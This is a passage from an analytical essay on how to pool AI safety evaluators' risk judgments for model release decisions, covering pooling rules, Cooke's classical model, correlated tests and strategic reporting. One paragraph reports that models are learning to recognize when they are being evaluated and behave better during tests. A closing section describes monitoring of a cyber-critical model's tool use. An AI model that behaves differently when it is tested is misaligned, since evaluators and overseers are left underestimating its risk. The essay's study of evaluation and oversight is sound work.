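Law invariance matters if a decision maker lets insurers price part of a release's risk. If the combined measure is convex and law-invariant, and it values any amount of an insured loss, bought or sold, at a fixed premium per unit, it reduces to expected net loss. The premium must then equal the expected insured loss, which few insurers would accept. Limiting the amount can avoid this result, but not if the measure is coherent, because coherence extends proportional pricing from small amounts to large ones.

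### Recovering an evaluator's probabilities from its scores

In *Eliciting Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals*, Liebrich and Wang (2026) ask whether someone who sees only an evaluator's scores can work out its reference measure. They have in mind a regulator that receives risk estimates from a bank but doesn't know the bank's internal model, or doesn't trust what the bank has disclosed about it. Liebrich's uniqueness theorem helps because it shows that most risk measures have at most one atomless reference measure.

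Suppose C uses Expected Shortfall at the 5% level, and the decision maker asks for C's score for a loss of 1 if anything goes wrong. C thinks this has a probability of 0.10, so the loss covers the whole of the worst 5% and the score is 1. That reveals only that the probability is at least 0.05. The decision maker then splits the event into a catastrophe, a cyber incident and a biological incident. If C gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04, the scores are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. For events this small, each score is the probability divided by 0.05, so the total probability is

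0.05 × (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.10.

If the decision maker doesn't know the level either, they can find it by splitting all the possible outcomes into small enough events and adding up the scores. The total is 1 divided by the level, so a total of 20 means the level is 0.05.

For the entropic measure, the decision maker can estimate B's probability of a catastrophe by asking about smaller and smaller losses. With γ = 0.001, B's score for a loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe is 0.86% of the loss. For a loss of 100 it is 0.53%, and the percentage approaches B's probability of 0.5% as the loss shrinks. Value-at-Risk is harder, because the decision maker can tell from the score for a loss of 1 only whether the probability is above the chosen level, so Liebrich and Wang need a different method.

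The procedure can also show that a score doesn't come from a single law-invariant evaluator. Suppose an institute reports the higher of A's and C's expected losses but doesn't reveal that it has two teams. For losses of 1 that occur in only one of the three states, its scores are 0.98, 0.08 and 0.02. Dividing these by their sum, 1.08, gives the only candidate for a reference measure, with a probability of catastrophe of about 0.0185. The decision maker can then ask about a loss of 1 that occurs if the generator's reading is below 0.0185. Under the candidate, this loss has the same distribution as a loss of 1 in a catastrophe, but the institute scores it 0.0185 instead of 0.02, so the score isn't law-invariant under the candidate.

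Liebrich and Wang stress that their results are purely theoretical and do not provide an algorithm. In principle, the method needs the evaluator's score for every loss in a large class, and it can fail when there are only finitely many states. An evaluator who knows the purpose of the questions could also answer strategically. Still, a decision maker would learn more about C's probabilities from a few questions about small, clearly defined losses than from a single verdict on the whole release.

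## Combining judgments while new test results arrive

When a new test result comes in, each evaluator can update their own probabilities before anyone combines them, or the decision maker can combine the old probabilities and then update the combination. Under some combination rules, the order can change the decision.

A and C put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.001 and 0.02. Suppose both then see a test result that is ten times as likely if the release would end in catastrophe as if it would not. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by ten, which raises A's probability to 0.0099 and C's to 0.169. The table shows their combined probability with equal weights.

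| | Before the test | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 0.0105 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Geometric pool | 0.0045 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The gap in the first row is small but can change the decision. For a release that gains 100 if all goes well and loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, pooling first gives an expected net loss of 5.5, while updating first gives an expected net gain of 1.3.

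The linear pool's result depends on whether the decision maker pools or updates first, because updating a pool also changes the weights. C thought a catastrophe more likely than A did, and so gave this test result a higher probability. Bayes' rule therefore raises C's weight from 50% to about 54%. If A and C update separately and the decision maker then averages, the weights stay equal.

With two states, the geometric pool averages the evaluators' log odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. The test result adds log 10 to each evaluator's log odds, so it adds log 10 to the average whether the judgments are pooled before or after the result arrives.

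### External Bayesianity

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling and updating on the same information give the same result in either order. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, credit the condition to Albert Madansky (1964) and show why every geometric pool meets it. Let L(s) be the probability of the test result in state s. If the evaluators update first, the pooled probability of s is proportional to

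[P_A(s)L(s)]^w × [P_C(s)L(s)]^(1−w) = P_A(s)^w × P_C(s)^(1−w) × L(s),

because the weights add up to 1. The right-hand side is the geometric pool of the original probabilities, updated once. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proves that under some technical conditions no other formula has this property, provided the evaluators agree on L.

Dietrich and List warn that without external Bayesianity, someone could influence the outcome by choosing when to disclose information. In the example with a gain of 100, a developer that already had the test result would want to show it to A and C before they reported their probabilities, because the same rule would reject the release if the result arrived after the decision maker had pooled those probabilities.

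#### What each pool gives up

Under the linear pool, the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the evaluators give that event. Under the geometric pool, it can also depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. In the three-state example, A gives a contained incident 0.019 and C gives it 0.08, and their geometric pool is about 0.040. Suppose the list now splits contained incidents into cyber and biological ones. A gives these 0.018 and 0.001, and C gives them 0.005 and 0.075. The pooled probabilities of the two kinds add up to only 0.019, although neither evaluator has changed the total probability they give a contained incident. The linear pool gives 0.0495 with either list.

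*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula has both properties except one that copies a single evaluator. It also notes that Dennis Lindley, and Genest and Zidek (1986) in *Combining Probability Distributions*, doubted that this was a serious defect, since a pooled distribution is not one person's belief and need not behave like one. That view seems too relaxed for a release decision, because whoever writes the list of outcomes could then influence the verdict.

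The geometric pool also violates unanimity. Suppose a developer could replace some routine filters with an emergency shutdown. The change would be worth 1 if all went well and would reduce the loss from a catastrophe by 210, but it would add 60 to the loss from a contained incident, because every user would lose service. The change lowers expected net loss by 0.05 under A's probabilities and by 0.30 under C's, but raises it by 0.47 under their geometric pool.

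#### Private evidence

The case for external Bayesianity assumes that everyone sees the same result. In the earlier example, two evaluators started at one in 1,000, and each arrived at 0.0089 after finding a different warning sign. Their geometric pool is still 0.0089, although they have found two warning signs between them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes the geometric pool as the belief of someone whose evidence was as strong as the average of the experts' evidence, and asks why we should want the average.

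For evaluators who share only their starting point, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities instead. Here that means multiplying the two evaluators' odds and dividing by the odds they both started from. The result is 0.075, the same figure someone who had seen both signs would reach. If the evaluators had read the same file, this method would count the evidence twice.

### When the order should matter

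Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, questions whether the order of pooling and updating should be irrelevant. In one of his examples, Alice gives a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak. If they update first, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and an equal average of their new opinions gives "mild" a probability of 1/2. If they pool first and then update, the probability is 1/11. Yang finds the lower figure reasonable because Alice, unlike Bob, had thought an outbreak unlikely.

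A decision maker who pools the evaluators' judgments again after every result may buy a bet and then sell it at a loss. Before the test, they would pay up to 0.096 for a ticket that pays 1 if a catastrophe happens, with a refund if the test came out some other way. After the result, they would sell the ticket for 0.090. O'Connor and colleagues, whom Yang cites, show that repeated linear pooling can lead someone to accept bets that guarantee a loss. Pooling once and then updating the pooled judgment avoids this, but the decision maker needs to know what the evaluators thought before the test.

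Yang also proves that, with at least four states, a rule must copy a single evaluator if it respects unanimity, never turns against an option when every evaluator becomes more favorable to it, and gives the same result in both orders. He therefore weakens the last condition, requiring the same result only when the evaluators had all given the new evidence the same probability, so that the evidence doesn't indicate who is the better forecaster. The linear pools are exactly the rules that satisfy this weaker condition and the other two.

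The set-of-weights rule follows from a still weaker pair of conditions, which apply only when the evaluators agreed on how likely the evidence was. The first allows updating before pooling to give a more cautious judgment than pooling before updating, but never a less cautious one. The second requires both orders to give the same judgment, but only when the evidence rules out just one state.

Yang allows the extra caution because an updated opinion doesn't show what the person would have thought if the evidence had been different. Suppose Alice puts the chance that a patient is healthy at 0.9 after a good test result. She might have said 0.5 after a bad one, or 0.9 whatever the test showed. Safety evaluators can also stick to the same judgment whatever the tests show, and you can't tell from their final reports whether they would have.

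### Planning to release, then refusing

Suppose the decision maker applies the strictest-evaluator rule to A and C, judging each plan by whichever of their two priors is worse for that plan. A test is due before the developer decides on the two-state release, which gains 10 or loses 1,000. After a good result, the developer could proceed with the release. A bad result would rule it out but reveal a flaw that the developer could fix in models already in use, a benefit of 20. A and C each assign the same overall probability to catastrophe as before, but they also disagree about the test.

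| | A | C | Worse of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a good result | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| Probability of catastrophe after a good result | 0.0005 | 0.014 | |
| Before the test: plan to release if the result is good | −10.5 | −7.9 | −7.9 |
| Before the test: plan never to release | −2 | −10 | −2 |
| After a good result: release | −9.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Before the test, the decision maker prefers the plan to release. After the good result arrives, releasing scores 4.1 and withholding scores zero, and the decision maker refuses to release. Economists call this reversal dynamic inconsistency.

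A has favored the release all along, and C has opposed it. But C also expected the test to find a flaw, and before the test that expected benefit offset C's fear of the release. After a good result, C no longer expects that benefit, so nothing offsets the fear.

The reversal comes from taking the worst case over several probability models, when different models can be the worst for different plans. Someone who applies the entropic measure to a single model is also cautious, but never reverses a plan in this way, because the expectation inside the formula can be calculated one stage at a time.

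### Enlarging the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, prove that a decision maker who follows maxmin expected utility at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when the set of priors is "rectangular" and each prior is updated by Bayes' rule. With one test and two possible results, a set is rectangular if it contains every model of the form

m(good) × p(· | good) + m(bad) × p′(· | bad),

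where m, p and p′ are any priors in the set. One prior supplies the probabilities of the results, and others may supply what to believe after each.

For A and C, this adds a model that combines A's 0.9 chance of a good result with C's 0.014 chance of catastrophe after a good result. Under this model, the plan to release scores 0.9 × 4.14 − 2 ≈ 1.7, while never releasing still scores −2 at worst. The decision maker now plans not to release and sticks to the plan.

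The drawback of making the set rectangular is that the decision then depends on a model neither evaluator believes. Epstein and Schneider reply that the set used for decisions need not be the set of models anyone considers possible, since it also reflects reasoning backward from later choices. They concede that in some settings making the set rectangular reverses an intuitive ranking. A rectangular set is also specific to one schedule of information, so someone has to rebuild it if the developer adds a test or changes what a test will reveal.

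Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, reach the same enlarged set by starting from a panel of experts. The panel ranks one policy above another only if every expert does. When the experts don't all agree, the decision maker goes by the worst case. The paper then adds imaginary experts, each with a veto. The new panel must keep the old one's range of opinions about the test results and about what follows each result, and it may not agree on any ranking that the old panel did not. Adding as many experts as these conditions allow gives the paper's "coherent precautionary restriction".

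Their own example shows how much harm this can do. All the experts agree that the climate has a one-in-three chance of low sensitivity to carbon dioxide, but they have no idea how to divide the rest between medium and high. One policy succeeds only if sensitivity is low, and another only if it is medium or high. Every expert prefers the second, which has a two-in-three chance of success. Now suppose a study will reveal whether sensitivity is high. In the enlarged set, the probability of low sensitivity runs from 1/9 to 1, so the first policy's lowest chance of success is 1/9 and the second's is zero. The decision maker therefore chooses the first policy, even though all the real experts prefer the second.

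Another fix is to change how a cautious decision maker updates on new results, so that they still carry out the original plan. Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* studies rules that do this. In the example, the decision maker would have to discard, after the good result, any mixture of A's and C's models that gave C more than about 80% of the weight. That would mean ignoring C's strongest objections because they conflict with the plan, which is hard to defend at a safety checkpoint.

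### Is changing one's mind a fault?

Repairing this makes sense even though people ought to change their minds when they see new evidence. The good result lowered both evaluators' probabilities of catastrophe, and the decision maker could have worked out beforehand what each of them would say, so the refusal is not a response to anything unexpected.

Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* offers a better defense. A decision maker would like to allow any attitude to uncertain probabilities, ignore outcomes that can no longer happen, and be dynamically consistent, but cannot fully do all three. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency, on the condition that people foresee their later choices and pick the best plan they will actually follow. In the example, the decision maker should expect to refuse and value the test at −2 instead of −7.9.

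Such a person would give up as much as 5.9 for a device that released the model automatically after a good result. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that preferences of this kind can lead people to avoid information, which most economists would consider absurd. Siniscalchi replies that these people want commitment. If they could bind themselves to any plan, free information would never make them worse off.

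For a release decision, Siniscalchi's position seems the most reasonable. Once the test has found no flaw, the benefit of finding one doesn't protect anybody, so the decision maker is right to leave it out. But it would be a mistake to spend money or make promises before the test without taking the later refusal into account.

### A staged release with a checkpoint

Suppose a developer gives a limited group access to a model, and the evaluators decide on full release at a checkpoint some weeks later. Before the trial starts, each evaluator should write down how likely each possible result is and what they would conclude from it. The decision maker can then see whether the plan will still look right at the checkpoint. These records also make it possible to combine the evaluators' judgments first and update the combined judgment when the results arrive, and they reveal any evaluator who would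 report the same thing whatever the results.

They may show that the trial can't settle anything. C would accept the two-state release only if the probability of a catastrophe fell from 0.02 to below 0.0099. A clean trial would lower it that far only if a dangerous model were less than half as likely as a safe one to produce a clean trial. If a safe model has a 95% chance of doing so, a dangerous one must have less than about a 47% chance. A few weeks with a few thousand well-behaved users may reveal far too little about a rare catastrophe to meet that condition, in which case C would reject the release at the checkpoint whatever the trial showed.

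The decision maker should also settle the list of outcomes, the combining rule, the order of pooling and updating, and the dates on which all the evaluators receive results simultaneously. Otherwise, the developer could gain an advantage by redrawing a category or holding back a result for a week. If the rule relies on a rectangular set of priors, the decision maker must also fix the schedule of tests.

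It makes sense to commit firmly to stopping after certain bad results, since a developer with customers waiting will be tempted to explain them away. A promise to proceed after a good result is riskier, because it would bind the decision maker even if an evaluator still expected more harm than benefit. The developer also needs some protection against evaluators who keep raising their requirements. An evaluator who wrote down that a clean trial would be enough, but still refuses to approve the release after one, should have to say what they have learned since. If the trial turns up something nobody had listed, the release should stay at its current stage while the evaluators reconsider, because none of their recorded answers covers it.

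## Choosing the weights: track record, shared evidence and incentives

The axioms lead to a set of weights over the evaluators but don't determine which weights belong in it. That choice can determine whether a release passes. With equal weights for A, B and C, the three-state release has an expected net loss of 1.15 and fails, but it would pass if C's weight fell below about 27%. A decision maker needs a reason to favor some weights over others, and the most obvious is that some evaluators have been right more often.

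### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the 1980s to turn experts' track records into weights. Analysts have since used it to assess nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the formulas.

The analyst starts with questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the true answer lies below them. The numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If p₁ to p₄ are these probabilities and s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares over N questions, the analyst calculates

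T = 2N [ s₁ log(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ log(s₄/p₄) ].

The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a T of 1.78 and a calibration score of 0.62. An expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 has a T of 12.4 and a score of 0.006, because eight answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only two should have.

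An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score. For each question, this is the sum of p log(p/r) over the four bins, where r is the share of the plausible range that a bin covers. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score. The result is a linear pool with unequal weights. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does. For example, if the overconfident evaluator had twice the other's information score, it would still get only about 2% of the weight, even without a cutoff.

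### How well performance weights work

Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of the first 45 studies. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out, that comparison scored the pooled judgments on the same questions, and with the same formula, used to set the weights.

A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and scores the pools on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 later studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33, down from 32 when the same questions served both purposes. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better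 in 42. Their forecasts were more informative but less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were due only to luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

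Performance weighting improved single best estimates only modestly. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted pool of the experts' full distributions. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from asking the experts about their uncertainty, and the weights reduced the error by a further factor of about 1.13.

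Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how the method performs on new questions. He removed one question at a time, set the weights on the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, instead split the questions in 13 studies into halves and found that performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons.

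Cooke's objection to removing single questions is a good one. Suppose two experts give heads a probability of 0.8 and 0.2, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. Weighting the experts by how well they predicted the tosses gives them equal weight. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, which lowers the pool's probability for that tail from 0.5 to 0.32. Removing a head lowers the pool's probability for that head by the same amount. Still, Cooke co-wrote both of the larger validation studies, which mainly use his own scores to evaluate the pools.

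The weights can also be unstable. For a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible group of 13 questions. Seven experts had all the weight in some groups and none in others. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments, while many studies ask each expert only about ten questions.

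How well performance weights work also depends on the conditions of the study. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes a World Health Organization study whose 72 experts answered remotely and had never used the method before. Performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of its panels, compared with 97% in other studies, even though the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. More confident experts also tended to be less accurate, which is a reason not to weight evaluators by their stated confidence.

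### Track records for AI

An evaluator's track record in another field may be weak evidence of how well they judge AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. A decision maker who had weighted forecasters by their accuracy on geopolitical events would have given the most weight to one of the least accurate groups on AI.

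AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic about the pace, as was *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

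These results are weaker evidence about the forecasters than the number of questions suggests. Most of the questions depend on how fast AI improved, so someone who guessed the trend correctly would do well on nearly all of them. Calleo finds the same problem in the classical model, which treats the questions as independent. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If our 20 questions carried only as much as 12, the overconfident evaluator's calibration score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.06, enough to pass the usual 5% test. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them carries no more information than about 15 independent questions.

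Forecasting progress also differs from judging a release, because someone can be right about how quickly models improve and wrong about how well a safeguard works. A release decision needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if the developer releases the model. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but researchers don't yet know how far this extends to other kinds, including conditional ones.

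Language models can answer many test questions cheaply. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of these models. Equal averaging does well when all the models are strong but becomes fragile when unreliable ones are added. Cooke's weights can identify the unreliable models.

#### Catastrophes leave almost nothing to score

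The classical model tests whether 5% of the true answers fall in an evaluator's 5% tail. Testing a probability of 0.001 in the same way would take thousands of comparable releases, and a single failure among them might be catastrophic.

Scoring evaluators on common events instead can mislead the decision maker about rare ones. Suppose A and C start with equal weights, and 50 comparable releases produce one contained incident and no catastrophe. This record is about 15 times as likely under A's probabilities as under C's, so Bayes' rule raises A's weight to 94%. The pooled probability of a catastrophe then falls from 0.0105 to about 0.002. But the absence of catastrophes contributes only a factor of 2.6 to the likelihood ratio of 15. The rest comes from contained incidents, of which C had expected four, so C loses most of its influence over the catastrophe estimate mainly because it overestimated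 a different risk.

A useful warning can also damage an evaluator's record. If C's warning leads the developer to add safeguards and nothing goes wrong, C may look too pessimistic. Evaluators should therefore state which version of the model and its safeguards each prediction covers. Decision makers could score predictions about results that arrive soon, such as the model's scores on other evaluators' tests or the number of incidents in the first three months. A bad record on these predictions would be a reason to reduce an evaluator's weight, but a good record would not confirm an estimate that a catastrophe has a probability of 0.001.

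### Evaluators who share evidence

Several evaluators who reach the same conclusion from the same tests provide less evidence than they would if each had run separate tests. Suppose a decision maker thinks the two-state release, which gains 10 or loses 1,000, has a 10% chance of catastrophe. Five evaluators then each report a clean result that, taken alone, is four times as likely if the release is safe as if it is catastrophic.

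| How the five results are related | Worth how many independent results | Probability of catastrophe | Expected net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 5 | 0.0001 | −9.9 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.011 | 1.0 |
| All from the same test | 1 | 0.027 | 17.3 |

Someone who wrongly treats the results as independent approves the release with great confidence. The middle row assumes normally distributed errors and identical readings. Under these assumptions, n results with correlation r provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, it would take seven evaluators to justify this release, and even an unlimited number would provide only as much evidence as two independent ones.

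Safety evaluators can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that outside testers often share a single access point with usage limits, which prevents large or thorough evaluations. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan also told Axios that models are learning to recognize when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves better during tests, every evaluator may underestimate its risk.

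Averaging the evaluators' probabilities avoids multiplying the same evidence, but it gives too much weight to a test that many evaluators use. If D and E rely entirely on A's tests, the three could share one weight. Adding D and E to the panel would then leave the combined score at 1.15 instead of lowering it to −2.52.

#### When nobody knows the correlation

Often the decision maker knows roughly how reliable each test is but not how the results are correlated. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, whatever the correlation. It proves that with two states and two actions, this strategy is to rely on the single best test and ignore the rest.

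We can restate their medical example as a release that gains 30 if the model is safe and loses 20 if it is dangerous, with each equally likely. Test 1 passes 90% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones. Test 2 passes 50% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. Releasing whenever Test 1 passes has an expected gain of

½ (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5,

while relying on Test 2 gives 6.5. If the tests were independent, releasing when either one passes would do slightly better, at 8.75. But if the dangerous models that pass Test 2 are all ones that Test 1 catches, and the safe models that pass Test 2 would pass Test 1 anyway, the gain falls to 7.5.

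No other rule can guarantee more than 8.5, because every model that passes Test 2 might also pass Test 1. Safe and dangerous models would then each have a 40% chance of passing only Test 1. Releasing a model with that result would still be worthwhile, since the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, so Test 2 would never change the decision.

Combining tests becomes useful when there are more options. Suppose the developer can also choose a wider release that gains 50 or loses 50. Moving from the limited release to the wider one adds a gain of 20 or a loss of 30, and Test 2 is the better test for deciding whether to make that move. The developer could withhold a model that fails both tests, give a limited release to one that passes exactly one, and give the wider release to one that passes both. This guarantees an expected gain of 12, compared with 10 from the best use of either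 test alone. A staged release can therefore use different tests for different stages.

De Oliveira and colleagues show that a common origin can produce any pattern of agreement, so knowing that the evaluators all relied on the developer's files doesn't narrow down the possible correlations. The decision maker would need to know which files each evaluator used and how they used them.

Relying only on the best source seems too extreme as a general policy, because it ignores a second warning that may be independent. It also requires knowing each test's error rates, which nobody can measure well for catastrophes. But it shows that adding evaluators doesn't always improve a guarantee.

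### Exaggeration

So far the evaluators have reported what they believe, but averaging their scores may give them a reason not to. B's honest score is −2.7, which makes the average 1.15, so the release fails. If B reports a 0.0015 chance of catastrophe instead of 0.005, B's score falls to about −6.2, the average drops just below zero and the release passes.

C can respond in the same way, and has more room to. An expected net loss can range from −10, the loss when all goes well, to 1,000. Even if A and B both report −10, C can block the release by reporting anything above 20, which only requires raising its probability of catastrophe from 0.02 to about 0.026. Averaging exaggerated scores can therefore give the most worried evaluator a veto. With weights between 0.2 and 0.5, C doesn't need to exaggerate, because its honest 14.2 outweighs two scores of −10.

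Scoring rules can reward honesty on questions whose answers become known. Clemen asked whether the classical model rewards honesty on each question, and Aspinall and colleagues replied that it does so in the long run, when experts can maximize their expected score only by stating their true opinions. But an evaluator who earns a high weight on such questions can still exaggerate the chance of a catastrophe, because the correct answer may never be known.

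#### Moulin's theorem

A rule is strategy-proof if no evaluator can get a result it prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategy-proof if each evaluator wants the combined score to be as close as possible to its own. For example, evaluator A's score is −8.04 and the median is −2.7, so A wants a lower median. Reporting a score below −8.04 wouldn't change the median, and reporting one above −2.7 would raise it.

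In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin described every rule of this kind. He assumed that each person has a favorite result and, on either side of it, prefers results closer to it. He also assumed that the rule uses only the reported favorites and is anonymous, meaning it treats everyone alike. With n people, the strategy-proof rules are then exactly those that take the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers, often called phantom voters, any of which can be infinite.

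With three evaluators there are four phantoms. Two at minus infinity cancel out two at plus infinity, which leaves the ordinary median. One at minus infinity and three at plus infinity give the highest report, while three at minus infinity and one at plus infinity give the lowest. If the phantoms are minus infinity, 0, 0 and plus infinity, the result for A, B and C is 0.

#### Why only the strictest-evaluator rule is convex

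The strictest-evaluator rule is the only rule that meets Moulin's conditions for every possible list of scores and also satisfies two of the axioms for risk measures. The first axiom is translation invariance, which means that adding the same amount to every score adds that amount to the result. The second is convexity, which the combined measure must satisfy for every panel whose members judge by expected net loss. The following derivation uses Moulin's theorem to show this.

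Translation invariance rules out finite phantoms. For any finite phantom, we can place some reports below it and the others above it so that the phantom is the median. Adding a small amount to every report then leaves the result unchanged, though translation invariance requires it to rise by the same amount. In the last example, adding 1 to all three scores still gives 0. All the phantoms must therefore be infinite, so the rule picks a report by its rank, such as the lowest or the second lowest.

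A rule that picks the rth lowest of n scores, where r is less than n, is not convex. Suppose each of the n evaluators is certain of a different state. Release X has no loss in r of these states and a loss of 1 in each of the others. Release Y is the same except that its r states with no loss are a different set. Each release gets r scores of zero, so its combined score is zero. Convexity would then require an equal mixture of X and Y to have a combined score of zero or less. But fewer than r evaluators give the mixture a score of zero, so its combined score is at least ½.

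The median's failure to preserve convexity is the case where r is 2 and n is 3. The only remaining rank is the highest, and taking the highest score always preserves convexity.

The derivation depends on all its assumptions. Without anonymity, always copying one named evaluator would also qualify, and so would taking the highest score within a fixed group. A decision maker who can't release a model partially has less reason to require convexity and could use the median. A decision maker who trusts the evaluators to be honest could keep a narrower set of weights.

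The most doubtful assumption is that each evaluator wants the combined score to match its own honest estimate of the risk. A strategy-proof rule leads each evaluator to report the combined score it would like to see, which may not be that estimate. An evaluator that wants to block a competitor's model can report a very high score and will succeed under the strictest-evaluator rule. The assumption can also fail when evaluators learn from one another. If C thinks A might know something C doesn't, C may not want the result to equal its own first estimate.

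### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Outside evaluators also have to consider how their reports might affect their future access to models. According to Axios, safety testing depends on companies voluntarily giving evaluators access to unreleased models. Chan said of these companies that "you have to stay on their good side," and attributed short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. Some testers said they now got days instead of weeks to test a model.

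An evaluator in this position may report less risk than it privately believes. If A, B and C each report a score 1.5 lower than they believe, the average falls from 1.15 to −0.35 and the release passes. Under the strictest-evaluator rule the release still fails, because the highest score falls only to 12.7. But that rule gives the developer a strong reason to keep C off the panel, because without C the highest score is −2.7 and the release passes. Removing C would also lower both the average and the median to −5.37.

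Even a strategy-proof rule can't prevent this, since it protects only against false reports from panel members. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the evaluators, and the developer should have to commit to giving them access before any results are in. The decision maker should treat a missing report as a reason to wait. Otherwise a developer could avoid an unfavorable score by giving the evaluator too little time to finish.

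## How existing release procedures combine judgments

Developers and governments already combine evaluators' judgments when they decide on a release. Their written procedures mostly specify who decides and let that person or body weigh conflicting advice without a formula. Matching each procedure to a formal rule therefore requires interpretation.

### Company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the model needs such safeguards during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. The group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

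This resembles a single decision maker taking advice. The group has no veto or vote, and leadership could side with the most worried adviser on one release and with the majority on the next, so nobody can tell in advance how much a dissenter's judgment will count. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally omit the level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. In risk-measure terms, OpenAI has promised to stay inside an acceptance set without specifying the set's boundary.

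Parts of the procedure are stricter and work like the strictest-evaluator rule, under which one objection is enough. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

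Doubt can also be enough to trigger precautions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it acted without waiting for confirmation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new requirement to monitor Astra whenever it used tools. If the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

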